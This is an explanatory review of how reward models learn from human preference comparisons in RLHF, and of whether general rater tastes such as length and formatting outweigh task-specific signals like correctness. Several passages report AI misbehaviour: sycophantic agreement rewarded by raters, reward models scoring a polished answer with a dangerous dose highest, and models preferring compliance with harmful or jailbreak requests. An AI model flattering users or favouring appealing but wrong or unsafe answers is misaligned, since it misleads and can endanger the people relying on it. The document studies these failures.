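# General rater preferences and task-specific signal in human preference data

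## How human comparisons train a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI language models on people's judgments of their answers. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those picks, and the language model then trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. One reward model usually learns from comparisons across many tasks, including code, poems, factual questions and summaries. It may learn what makes an answer right for the task at hand, or it may mostly learn what people like in any answer, such as length, tidy formatting, a confident tone and willingness to comply.

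RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, current version November 2026) describes it alongside instruction tuning, which uses example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result. Lambert describes preference tuning, the stage that includes RLHF, as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Some developers divide the tasks accordingly. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a training recipe for reasoning models, keeps maths and competitive-programming prompts out of its RLHF stage because automatic checkers are more reliable for them. In early experiments, including the maths prompts lowered the score on AIME25, a competition-maths benchmark, by 2%. Under this division, reward models handle the tasks that are hard to check, many of which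 still have objectively better and worse answers.

### Collecting the comparisons

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which a rater chose over the other. A rater is a person, hired or volunteer, who compares or scores model responses. The prompts can cover a mix of tasks. For its InstructGPT project, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and took most of the prompts from customers of its test interface (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Open-ended writing made up 45.6% of the prompts, open question answering 12.4%, brainstorming 11.2% and summarisation 4.2%. The reward model trained on about 33,000 prompts. A contractor ranked four to nine responses to each one, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

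Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40,476 comparisons for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a more recent open dataset that relies more on specialists. Of these, 46% were general, 22% code, 20% multilingual and 12% science and engineering. More than 6,400 raters took part, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers. Three to five people rated each pair on a six-step scale and justified their choice in a sentence or two. The researchers then kept the three ratings that agreed best and dropped the pair if even those differed widely. It is hard to say how closely such data resemble what the leading companies use because, as Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, the balance of human and AI labels behind the latest models is unknown.

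Developers commonly reduce each rating to a win or loss before training, which discards most of the information behind it. A rater who chose a response for its correct arithmetic and a rater who chose it for its neat headings produce the same label. A win also does not mean that the response was correct because, as Lambert points out, it only had to beat the alternative, and both may have been wrong.

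### Fitting the scores

A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number, r(x, y). Developers usually build one by giving a language model a new final layer that outputs a single score. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams from match results:

P(A chosen over B, given prompt x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

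The difference between the two scores is the reward gap. A gap of 0 predicts an even split among raters, a gap of 1.0 predicts that 73% will choose A, and a gap of 2.0 predicts 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices raters actually made become as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

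The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1.0 higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when the two scores are equal, and 1.31 when the rejected response scores 1.0 higher. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

Unlike a response in a preference dataset, a sports team plays many matches, so its strength can be estimated from its record alone. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) note in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that each model in a public chatbot ranking had played more than 26,000 matches on average, while a response in a preference dataset is typically compared with one other response, once. A single comparison is not enough to estimate each response's strength separately, so the reward model has to predict it from features that many texts share. The loss does not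 specify which features to use.

Only the gap enters the loss, and this has a consequence that is easy to miss. Add any constant c(x) to the scores of all responses to one prompt, and it cancels:

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the loss nor any predicted choice. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that it also leaves the best policy under the usual training objective unchanged (the policy is the language model being trained to produce high-reward responses). So a score of 5 for a recipe and 2 for a legal answer does not show that the recipe is better. Scores can also vary widely between prompts without the prompt affecting which response wins. Sun and colleagues see no inherent reason to compare only responses to the same prompt. Comparisons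 across prompts would put the scores on a common scale, but the standard datasets do not contain them.

### Using the scores

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A policy that chases the score without limit drifts towards text on which the reward model is unreliable, so the objective includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model:

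maximise the average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and β sets the price of moving.

Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, with no further training. Developers also use reward scores to filter data. They may fine-tune a model on its own highest-scoring responses, or pair the best responses with the worst to make new preference data. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, fits the policy directly to preference pairs without a separate reward model, under the same Bradley–Terry assumption.

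Nearly all of these uses rank responses to a single prompt, so the per-prompt constants don't affect the results. A filter that applies one cut-off score to every prompt is an exception, because it depends on constants that training does not determine.

### General preferences and task-specific signal

A task-general preference is a consistent liking or dislike for some feature of responses across many kinds of task. Task-specific signal is the part of a rater's choice that depends on what the prompt asks for, such as whether the answer is correct. A reward model has to combine both in a single score. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from the same course, gives a small example in which a rater sees "Paris." beside a longer reply that adds some history and the Eiffel Tower, and chooses the longer one. Both replies name the right city, and whether the extra detail improves the answer depends on what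 the person wanted.

A general preference can be legitimate. Clear writing helps in both a tax explanation and a bug report, and a reward model that ignored it would be worse. A style feature is a property of presentation, such as length, bold text, lists or tone, that can change while the content stays the same. Style features can also be part of the task. Some of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected set length limits, such as two paragraphs or less. Wang and colleagues told their code raters to look for sufficient comments and an established coding style as well as working code. A reward model trained only on those code pairs did poorly on the code sections of two benchmarks, with 65.5% and 54.8% accuracy. The researchers suspect this is because both benchmarks measure only correctness. A programmer who has to maintain the code might still prefer the responses the raters chose.

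On the side of the reward model, the matching distinction comes from Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*. They write the reward as a sum:

r(x, y) = prompt-free reward(y) + prompt-related reward(x, y)

The prompt-free reward depends only on the response, while the prompt-related reward depends on both the prompt and the response. The reward gap between two responses splits into the same two parts. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that treating the total reward as the sum of these parts is an assumption. A real reward model might, for instance, multiply a bonus for length by a judgment of relevance. Estimating the two parts also takes extra work because it requires scores for the same responses under other prompts.

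A scorer that never sees the prompt can still judge more than surface features. For example, it could rightly mark down "Sydney is the capital of Australia", which is false whatever the prompt. But it cannot tell when a true, well-written response answers a different question, or when a good long response was given to someone who asked for a short one.

### A worked example

Take two responses about vaccines. One fills four paragraphs under bold headings, and the other is a single accurate sentence. The prompt is "Explain to my class how vaccines work", and the reward model scores the long response 1.0 higher, so it predicts that 73% of raters would choose it. Suppose that 0.8 of this gap is prompt-free, because the model scores long responses with headings higher under any prompt. The remaining 0.2 is prompt-related, because a class needs an explanation. (The numbers are invented.)

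If the prompt changes to "How do vaccines work? One sentence only.", the short response becomes the right one, and the prompt-related part reverses from +0.2 to −0.2. The prompt-free part stays the same by definition.

new gap = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and σ(0.6) ≈ 0.65

The long response still ranks higher, and the model predicts that about 65% of raters would choose it. The ranking would change only if the prompt-related part fell below −0.8.

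Optimisation turns this modest preference into a near-certainty. Best-of-n with these two candidates returns the long response every time, rather than 65% of the time. Under the reinforcement learning objective, the best policy multiplies the starting odds between two responses by e^(gap/β). If the two responses were equally likely at the start and β is 0.1, a gap of 0.6 makes the long one about 400 times as likely as the short one.

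The first prompt would not have exposed the problem, because a reward model whose whole gap of 1.0 was prompt-related would have had the same loss on that pair. Mao and colleagues built training data that does expose it. They took existing pairs in which the longer response had won, added to each prompt a request for the shortest possible response, and swapped the labels so that the shorter response won.

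### Three versions of the claim

Someone who says that general preferences swamp the task-specific signal could mean any of these:

- General features of responses explain most of the predictable part of raters' choices.
- Reward models barely use the prompt when they rank responses.
- Training on these rewards makes answers more appealing without making them more correct.

The claim about raters can cover only the predictable part of their choices, because raters disagree. The contractors who labelled the InstructGPT data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so no model could have matched every choice. Even if the claim is true, it could be fairly harmless. If both responses in most pairs are correct, raters have little besides presentation to compare, and general features will explain most choices even though nobody overlooked an error.

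The claim about reward models could be true even if every rater read every prompt carefully, because the loss falls whenever the model uses a feature that helps predict the label. The claim can also be false in cases where the reward model still ranks responses wrongly. In the vaccine example, the gap fell from 1.0 to 0.6 with the new prompt, so the reward model clearly used the prompt, but it still gave the wrong response the higher score.

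Only comparing a model's answers before and after training can show whether the reward model improved them. Even if a large part of the reward model's score doesn't depend on the prompt, training with it might improve both appeal and correctness, since the two often go together. A reward model that tracked the prompt closely could still make answers worse if its raters had mistaken confident errors for correct answers.

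## Theory: why pooled comparisons may favour preferences shared across tasks

A reward model trained on many tasks at once could lean towards general preferences even if raters judged every answer carefully. There are four separate reasons to expect this, each of which holds in a simplified setting but only sometimes in a realistic one.

### Fewer comparisons for each task's own cues

In a dataset of 100,000 preference pairs spread evenly over 50 tasks, raters might like tidy formatting in every task but care about brevity only when the task is to write a headline. All 100,000 pairs would then help estimate the preference for formatting, but only the 2,000 headline pairs would help estimate the preference for brevity. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so the estimate for brevity would have a standard error about seven times as large (√50 ≈ 7.1).

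The difference matters little for strong preferences. If exactly one response in each pair has the feature, the standard errors under the Bradley–Terry model are about 0.006 for formatting and 0.045 for brevity. A brevity effect of 1.0 would therefore be about twenty times its standard error. Only a weak brevity effect, perhaps 0.05, would be hard to distinguish from noise.

A model that has one weight per feature for all tasks runs into a worse problem. Suppose the reward is

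r(x, y) = w₁ × formatting(y) + w₂ × brevity(y)

This formula gives brevity the same value for every prompt. If brevity is worth 1.0 for headlines and nothing in the other 49 tasks, and responses differ in brevity equally often in all 50, its fitted weight is close to the average, 1.0 / 50 = 0.02. Formatting, if worth 0.3 in every task, keeps its full weight. When a short, plain headline is compared with a long, formatted one, the true gap is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 in favour of the short headline, and 67% of raters would choose it. The pooled model computes 0.02 − 0.3 = −0.28, so it predicts 43% and ranks the pair wrongly, an error that more data of the same kind would not correct.

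Dilution needs a feature that varies outside its own task. Whether a program passes its tests never distinguishes two poems, so pairs of poems leave the weight on passing tests alone. Dilution also disappears once the prompt can interact with the feature:

r(x, y) = w₁ × formatting(y) + w₂ × brevity(y) + w₃ × brevity(y) × [x asks for a headline]

Here w₃ settles near 1.0 and w₂ near 0. Reward models built on language models process the prompt and response together, so they can represent interactions like this one. Sun and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions, the predicted choice probabilities of a neural reward model approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate. The proof assumes that a fixed embedding (a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response together) contains everything the reward depends on. The guaranteed rate of improvement also slows as the embedding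 gets longer, and language models use embeddings with thousands of numbers. The theorem therefore rules out permanent dilution in principle but gives only a weak guarantee for a dataset of realistic size.

Some features are also much harder to compute than others. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of maths, where checking an answer takes symbolic work but the level of detail is easy to see. If detailed responses win often across the dataset, training may raise the weight on detail on every task.

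Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse when preference training gives weight to a feature that doesn't affect quality. They split features into causal ones, which determine how good a response is, and spurious ones, which only accompany quality in the training data. In a linearised version of DPO, a spurious feature can gain weight because chosen responses have more of it on average. It can also gain weight by correlating with a causal feature, even if chosen and rejected responses have equal amounts of it. Moya and colleagues prove that either condition "generically" gives the spurious feature some weight, and that more data from the same source does not remove it. In a companion post, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, they report that a small neural network's accuracy on pairs with the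 correlation reversed stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

The word "generically" leaves out an important case. Suppose raters respond only to the causal features, their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and the model reads those features without error. The two effects then cancel, and the spurious weight shrinks to zero as data accumulate. Errors in reading the causal features break the cancellation. In a simple linear example with invented numbers, correctness and polish each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and raters care only about correctness:

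| How well the model reads correctness | Weight on correctness | Weight on polish |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| With noise as large as the signal | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Not at all | none | 0.50 |

The model gives polish more weight because polish helps predict qualities that the model cannot detect directly. It should therefore rely more on general features such as polish in tasks it judges badly, even if its raters did not.

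This does no harm while the correlation lasts. Moya and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter language model to choose between hotels, using data in which irrelevant facts, such as lobby size, correlated with hotel quality. The model chose correctly in 92% of cases while the correlation held, 74% when they removed it and 64% when they reversed it. But the training correlation was 0.99, which is probably far stronger than any link between polish and correctness in real answers.

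### Fitting the labels without the prompt

There are so many possible responses that a given pair usually appears in a dataset under only one prompt. Mao and colleagues point out that the loss on a pair falls whenever the score gap widens in favour of the preferred response, whether or not the prompt contributed to the gap. If no pair recurs with the opposite label, a flexible scorer that takes only the responses as input could in principle fit every label. Asking raters to rank many responses to one prompt, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, does not change this, because the added pairs all share that prompt.

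A scorer needs the prompt, however, when the same two responses appear under prompts that call for different winners. Suppose a dataset contains the long and short vaccine answers twice, once under a request for a lesson and once under a request for one sentence, with opposite labels. A scorer that doesn't use the prompt must give the same gap both times, so its lowest possible average loss is 0.69, at a gap of 0. One that uses the prompt can reach a gap of 2.0 in the right direction both times, for a loss of 0.13 on each pair.

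Without such reversals, we may be unable to tell from the labels which feature mattered. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one in preference data. If the longer answer in every pair is also the more complete one, a reward for length and a reward for completeness fit the labels equally well.

Still, the argument from separate pairs shows only that a reward model *could* ignore the prompt. Memorising the verdicts on 100,000 pairs would not help the model predict choices between new responses. For that it must learn regularities, and where raters took the request into account, regularities that involve the prompt will often predict better.

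A scorer that ignores the prompt can still apply task-specific standards, because the response usually shows what the task is. For example, it could reward Python code for working and sonnets for good metre.

This also makes the convergence theorem that Sun and colleagues proved less reassuring, since it applies to prompts and responses paired as they are in the training data. If responses in that data nearly always reveal their prompts, a scorer given only the response can be accurate there and still fail when the same response is paired with a different prompt.

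Mao and colleagues ran two small experiments on this. In the first, the longer response had won in 80% of pairs. On those pairs, the prompt-free part of the gap grew much faster than the prompt-related part, but on the 20% where the shorter response had won, the prompt-free part fell. The second experiment mixed their reversed-instruction pairs with the originals. A model that ignored the prompt would do poorly on this mix, yet the prompt-free part still dominated. Average accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models score the better of two responses higher, was 46.4%, compared with 52.0% for a model trained only on the original pairs.

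Training produced prompt neglect even where the data penalised it, so the lack of reversals in ordinary data cannot be the whole explanation. But both accuracies are close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the base model had only one billion parameters. Mao and colleagues also found signs of prompt neglect in a larger, fully trained reward model, and that finding is better evidence than these experiments.

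### Easy features and fading updates

How much a pair changes the model depends on how wrong the model still is about it. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, each pair's contribution to the update carries the weight 1 − σ(gap):

- 0.50 when the gap is 0
- 0.047 when the gap is 3 in favour of the chosen response
- 0.953 when the gap is 3 in favour of the rejected response

Once formatting alone gives the chosen response a lead of 3, the pair's weight falls to about 5% of the maximum, or about a tenth of its starting value. If that response was also correct, the model learns very little about correctness from the pair.

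*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect. It analyzes a class in which every example contains one feature and only a fraction contain a second. The network learns the rarer feature more slowly because the common one has already reduced the error. A pooled preference dataset has a similar structure, with formatting as the common feature and a task-specific cue as the rare one.

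*Gradient Starvation* (2020) analyses a linearised network trained with cross-entropy, the type of loss that reward models use. The network has two features, one stronger than the other, whose learning is coupled. The paper proves that making the strong feature stronger reduces how much the fully trained network responds to the weak one. In an illustration with points on a plane, the network separated two classes by their horizontal position and did not use their vertical position. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not change this.

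A head start does not require the easy feature to be right every time. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition under which a classifier learns a spurious feature first:

spurious strength × (2α − 1) > core strength

Here α is the share of examples in which the spurious feature points to the correct label. When α is 80%, the spurious feature must be about 1.7 times as strong as the core feature, which determines the label. The average loss on the other 20% of examples is then at least 0.69 for a period early in training, which is no better than giving both answers equal scores.

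Over a whole training run, the damage depends on how reliable the easy feature is. Suppose the longer response wins 80% of the time. The best-fitting gap for length is then ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39, which leaves a weight of 0.2 on the pairs that the long response won and 0.8 on the pairs that it lost. The average weight is

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

compared with 0.5 at the start. A correctness cue that agreed with every choice would still receive 64% of its original signal, much of it from the exceptions. To justify a typical gap of 3, length would have to predict about 95% of choices. At the InstructGPT contractors' 73% rate of agreement, no feature could predict more than about 84%.

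The illustration in *Gradient Starvation* fits this reasoning, because the network used both directions once a slight shift in the points meant that no straight line could separate the classes. Noise in human preferences should also give some protection against starvation, although a large model that passes over the data repeatedly can memorise individual pairs and reach large gaps anyway. Starvation can be useful if the strong feature remains reliable in use, because neglecting weaker features then prevents overfitting.

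Updates can also be weak on pairs that the model gets wrong. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the size of an update depends on the prediction error multiplied by the distance between the model's internal representations of the two responses. For the final scoring layer the relation is exact:

update size = (1 − σ(gap)) × ‖h(chosen) − h(rejected)‖

A refusal and a compliant answer have very different representations, while two programs that differ by one logical mistake have nearly identical ones. At equal prediction error, a pair whose representations are ten times as far apart produces an update ten times as large. Among the RewardBench categories, reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the weakest updates.

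Xie and colleagues then rescaled the updates to offset the distance, without changing the labels. Accuracy on reasoning pairs rose by 3 to 8 percentage points across two base models and two datasets. This is good evidence that the loss had limited learning from subtle differences, at least in models of two to three billion parameters. But it was not the main obstacle everywhere. On RM-Bench, a harder benchmark that targets subtle differences, one model trained with rescaled updates gained about one point overall and nothing on code.

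### Hidden context and the Borda count

Raters may apply standards that cannot be identified from the reward model's input. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as any information that affects raters' choices but does not reach the reward model. It could be who the rater was, what instructions they had, or whether they checked the facts.

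They prove that standard preference learning then ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all possible pairs, and a model that can give each response any score.

Suppose raters judge three answers to a medical question, and 70% of them do not check the dose while 30% do. The invented numbers below show how much each group would value each answer.

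| Answer | Value to the 70% | Value to the 30% | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished, with a dangerous dose | 3 | −10 | −0.9 | 0.70 |
| Plain and correct | 2 | 3 | 2.3 | 0.65 |
| Rambling but safe | 1 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.15 |

The polished answer beats each alternative 70% of the time. The plain answer beats the polished one 30% of the time and always beats the rambling one, so its average win rate is 65%. The reward model therefore scores the polished answer highest, although that answer is dangerous and has the lowest average value. A comparison records which answer a rater preferred but not by how much, so the −10 has no more influence than a −1 would.

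A Borda count can differ from majority rule. If only 60% of raters failed to check, the polished answer would score 0.60 and the plain one 0.70, so the plain answer would rank first even though most raters would choose the polished one in a direct comparison.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value, given mild conditions on the variation. In the medical example, by contrast, the variation is concentrated on the polished answer. No method that uses only comparisons can recover the average-value ranking in every case, however many comparisons it has.

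When tasks are pooled, the task is usually visible in the prompt, which the reward model receives, so the task is not hidden context. A sufficiently flexible model can learn a separate ranking for every prompt, and the Borda count then averages only over what remains hidden within each one. The theorem therefore does not imply that a reward model must average what raters want over code, poems and legal questions. A model that makes little use of the prompt does average over tasks in a loose sense, but the theorem still does not strictly apply, because its proof requires comparisons between every pair of alternatives and raters never compare a poem with a legal answer.

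The result does apply where the prompt does not show which standard raters used. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines comparisons made for helpfulness with others made for harmlessness, and the reward model gets no label for which is which. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of these prompts, the harmlessness model for 3.7% and the combined model for 25.1%. The combined model was also slightly worse than the helpfulness model at judging helpfulness, at 68.2% against 72.6%. Mixing standards did harm, but because the data did not record which standard raters had applied, not because the tasks varied.

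### When general preferences should win

The theory predicts that models will lean most towards general preferences when prompts rarely reverse them. If almost no prompts ask for a short answer, plain text or an admission of ignorance, a model that ignores such requests will perform only slightly worse overall. The number of tasks is a poor guide to how strongly a model will favour general preferences. With a fixed number of pairs, adding tasks leaves fewer pairs for each one, but it may also add prompts for which raters value a familiar feature differently. It is unclear from theory alone which effect is larger.

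Small models should rely more on polish, because they judge correctness less accurately. Whether a model is too small depends on the task. A model that judges summaries well may still rely on appearance when it scores a proof it cannot check.

Weak correctness labels have a more direct effect. If raters choose a right answer over a wrong one only 55% of the time, correctness adds just 0.2 to an answer's Bradley–Terry score, and a formatting advantage of 0.3 outweighs it however much data the model has. If they choose the right answer 90% of the time, correctness adds 2.2 and formatting rarely decides the outcome. The fault in the first case would be in the labels, since a reward model trained on them would accurately reproduce its raters' choices.

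General preferences should have much less influence when raters can recognise correct answers, right and wrong answers are similar in style, and the model is capable enough to tell them apart. In that case, more pairs for each task should strengthen the task-specific signal. When style and correctness nearly always go together in the training data, more pairs of the same kind should change little. The model could learn which of the two raters wanted only from pairs in which they conflict.

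## Statistical studies of what predicts raters' choices

Researchers can study what raters rewarded by measuring features of the two responses in each pair, such as length, tone or relevance, and fitting a regression that predicts the winner. In early studies, they chose the features in advance. In 2023, for example, Sharma and colleagues tested preference data for sycophancy and found that raters tended to favour responses that agreed with the user. Later researchers used an algorithm to find the features, or had enough votes to compare many at once.

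### How much of a choice anyone could predict

Because raters are inconsistent, a regression can capture nearly everything predictable about their choices and still leave most of the variation unexplained. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers, and favoured the same response 68.0% of the time. If a rater's two choices are independent draws with the same odds, no predictor could get more than about 80% of single choices right, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. About 64% of the variance in choices would then be noise and 36% would be predictable, so features that explained 18% of the variance would have explained half of the predictable part.

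Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 ratings from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people scored up to four models' answers to the same prompt. Which model wrote an answer and where it appeared on the screen explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings among answers to the same prompt. Adding twelve measured features, including length, lists, refusal phrases and similarity to the prompt, raised this to 25.6%. The features therefore added about 6 percentage points, or about a quarter of what the full regression explained. Their total influence may be larger, because some models tend to write longer answers and the regression attributes the effect of that tendency to the model rather than to length.

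Length had the strongest association with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on the 100-point scale. Similarity to the prompt came second, at 3.7 points, but it is a crude measure of relevance, and a better one might have shown a stronger association. A simple model with nearly the same features ranked 65.8% of new pairs correctly. If the 80% ceiling applied here, the model would have achieved about half of the possible improvement over guessing.

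Noise can also make superficial features look more important than they are. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes raters who have no real preference from raters who form one on the spot from whatever features stand out. The second group's choices might be easy to predict from bold headings, but the same raters might choose differently in another context.

### Letting an algorithm find the features

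Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that does not need a list of features in advance. They applied it to seven datasets:

- LMArena, a public website where visitors vote between answers from anonymous models
- Community Alignment, where one model writes four deliberately varied answers
- PRISM
- HH-RLHF
- PKU-SafeRLHF
- a collection of Reddit replies with their upvotes
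- the Tulu 3 preference mixture

The method converts each response into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and subtracts one response's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that re-describes its input with a few active features, then learns 32 features that capture how the responses in a pair tend to differ. On average only four are active for any one pair. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". Movva and colleagues kept a description only if a second model, applying it to 300 other pairs, got results that correlated with the feature. Finally, they estimated how each feature predicts the choice with length held fixed:

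P(A chosen) = σ(α + β × feature difference + γ × length difference)

To see how much the features capture, the study compared them with a reward model fine-tuned on the same data. It scored both by AUC, which measures how well a predictor separates wins from losses (0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect).

| Dataset | 32 features | Reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
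| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

The average share is 67%. Compressing the embeddings to 32 features preserved 84% of the gain available from the full embeddings.

This is the best evidence that a short list of response features can explain most of what a reward model predicts. But each dataset has its own 32 features, and those for Community Alignment include food, time management and sustainability, which are subjects rather than styles, so the list does not describe general preferences. The 67% is also a share of what one reward model could predict, and better predictors may exist. On HH-RLHF, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models on text alone, and all stayed below an AUC of 0.74. When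 they added length, refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt as explicit inputs, the best model reached 0.84.

A more serious limit is that Movva and colleagues first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems. They reasoned that correctness may mostly determine raters' choices on these questions and that text embeddings probably do not represent it. Their results therefore apply to open-ended conversation, where task-specific signal is harder to define, and cannot show that style outweighs correctness.

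### What the prompt adds

The 32 features come from the responses alone. To test whether the prompt would help, Movva and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the embeddings. Average AUC was 0.717 with responses only, 0.722 with the prompt included and 0.726 with prompt-response interaction terms.

This small gain does not show that raters ignored what the prompt asked for, because an answer can itself reveal the request. For example, an answer that begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000" includes both the destination and the budget. A simple classifier on general-purpose embeddings may also be unable to tell whether an answer meets a particular request. On HH-RLHF, where the response features recovered least, the interaction terms helped more than average, raising AUC from 0.647 to 0.674.

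A preference that looks general can be task-specific. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. The examples suggest that raters disliked this advice because it was irrelevant. When someone asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, for instance, the losing answer recommended renting or thrift shopping to protect the environment. A general dislike of environmental advice also seems less likely because 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these pairs might still learn to give answers about sustainability lower scores, even when a user has asked about it.

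### Preferences that hold and preferences that reverse

Raters consistently preferred direct, on-topic answers across the datasets, and they preferred structured formatting to plain paragraphs. In Community Alignment, direct and practical answers won 36 points more often, and answers written as prose instead of lists won 48 points less often. On LMArena, answers with headings, lists and bold text won 19 points more often.

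Formatting fits the definition of a task-general preference well, but directness is a less clear case. Although raters like relevant answers in every task, relevance depends on the prompt, so a reward model would have to use the prompt to learn this preference properly.

Many other preferences changed sign between datasets. Movva and colleagues had a language model label 10,000 pairs from each dataset for the same set of features, and again held length fixed. Flippant jokes raised the predicted chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena and lowered it on HH-RLHF. LMArena voters strongly favoured an informal tone, while informality had the largest negative effect of all among PRISM raters. Reddit users rewarded a critical stance that Community Alignment raters penalised.

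The sharpest conflict between the datasets was over refusals. On LMArena, answers that refused the user's request won 31 points less often, the largest effect in that dataset. In HH-RLHF, answers that went along with violent or illegal requests won 14 points less often than answers that refused.

These reversals are evidence against pooled data containing one uniform set of tastes. They do not show that raters adapt to the task, because the datasets also differ in their raters and in the models that wrote the answers. LMArena visitors judge answers to their own requests, while many HH-RLHF raters had instructions to look for harmlessness. Comparisons within one dataset test this better, and effects change direction less often there. In PRISM, Chen and colleagues found that the effect of length was larger in conversations on controversial topics and smaller when the prompt was short, but positive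 on average.

The responses raters choose between also limit what a dataset can show about their preferences. PRISM's answers come from 21 models, so they differ in style, tone and willingness to engage. In Community Alignment, one model writes every answer, and the answers differ more in content.

Raters may also disagree about a preference that holds across tasks. In Community Alignment, they disagreed more about paragraphs versus lists than about any other feature. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs, although the average preference was strongly for lists.

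### Relabelling the harmful examples

On LMArena, the anti-refusal feature was strongest in pairs where one model refused a harmful or sexual request and the other complied. Voters nearly always chose the model that complied. Movva and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a three-billion-parameter reward model on the edited data.

They tested the reward models on RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25% on the safety questions. The model trained on the original votes scored 8.9%, so it systematically preferred the unsafe answers. The model trained with 1,000 labels swapped scored 46.2%. Accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark, including maths and instruction following, stayed within the original margin of error.

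The experiment links a feature of the votes directly to what the reward model learned, which a regression alone cannot do. It also shows that a small group of similar pairs can determine a model's behaviour on one kind of prompt. The votes may still have accurately recorded what those users wanted, and calling them mistakes is a judgment about safety. The same edit moved 16 of 30 models on the leaderboard by at least 50 rating points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

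### Correctness in HelpSteer2

HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset from the NVIDIA team behind HelpSteer3-Preference, is a possible counterexample. About 1,000 raters scored responses from 0 to 4 for overall helpfulness and for four specific qualities. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports how closely each quality tracked helpfulness, alongside figures for the original HelpSteer dataset.

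| Score or measurement | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Length in characters | 0.20 | 0.08 |

In HelpSteer2, correctness scores share 89% of their variance with helpfulness scores (the squared correlation), and verbosity scores share less than 1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness became more important because the newer responses were nearly all coherent, with an average coherence score of 3.6 out of 4.

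In a follow-up study, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), raters compared the same responses directly, and the strength of their preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. Together, the two results suggest that raters mostly chose the answer they believed to be correct, the opposite of what the claim about general preferences predicts.

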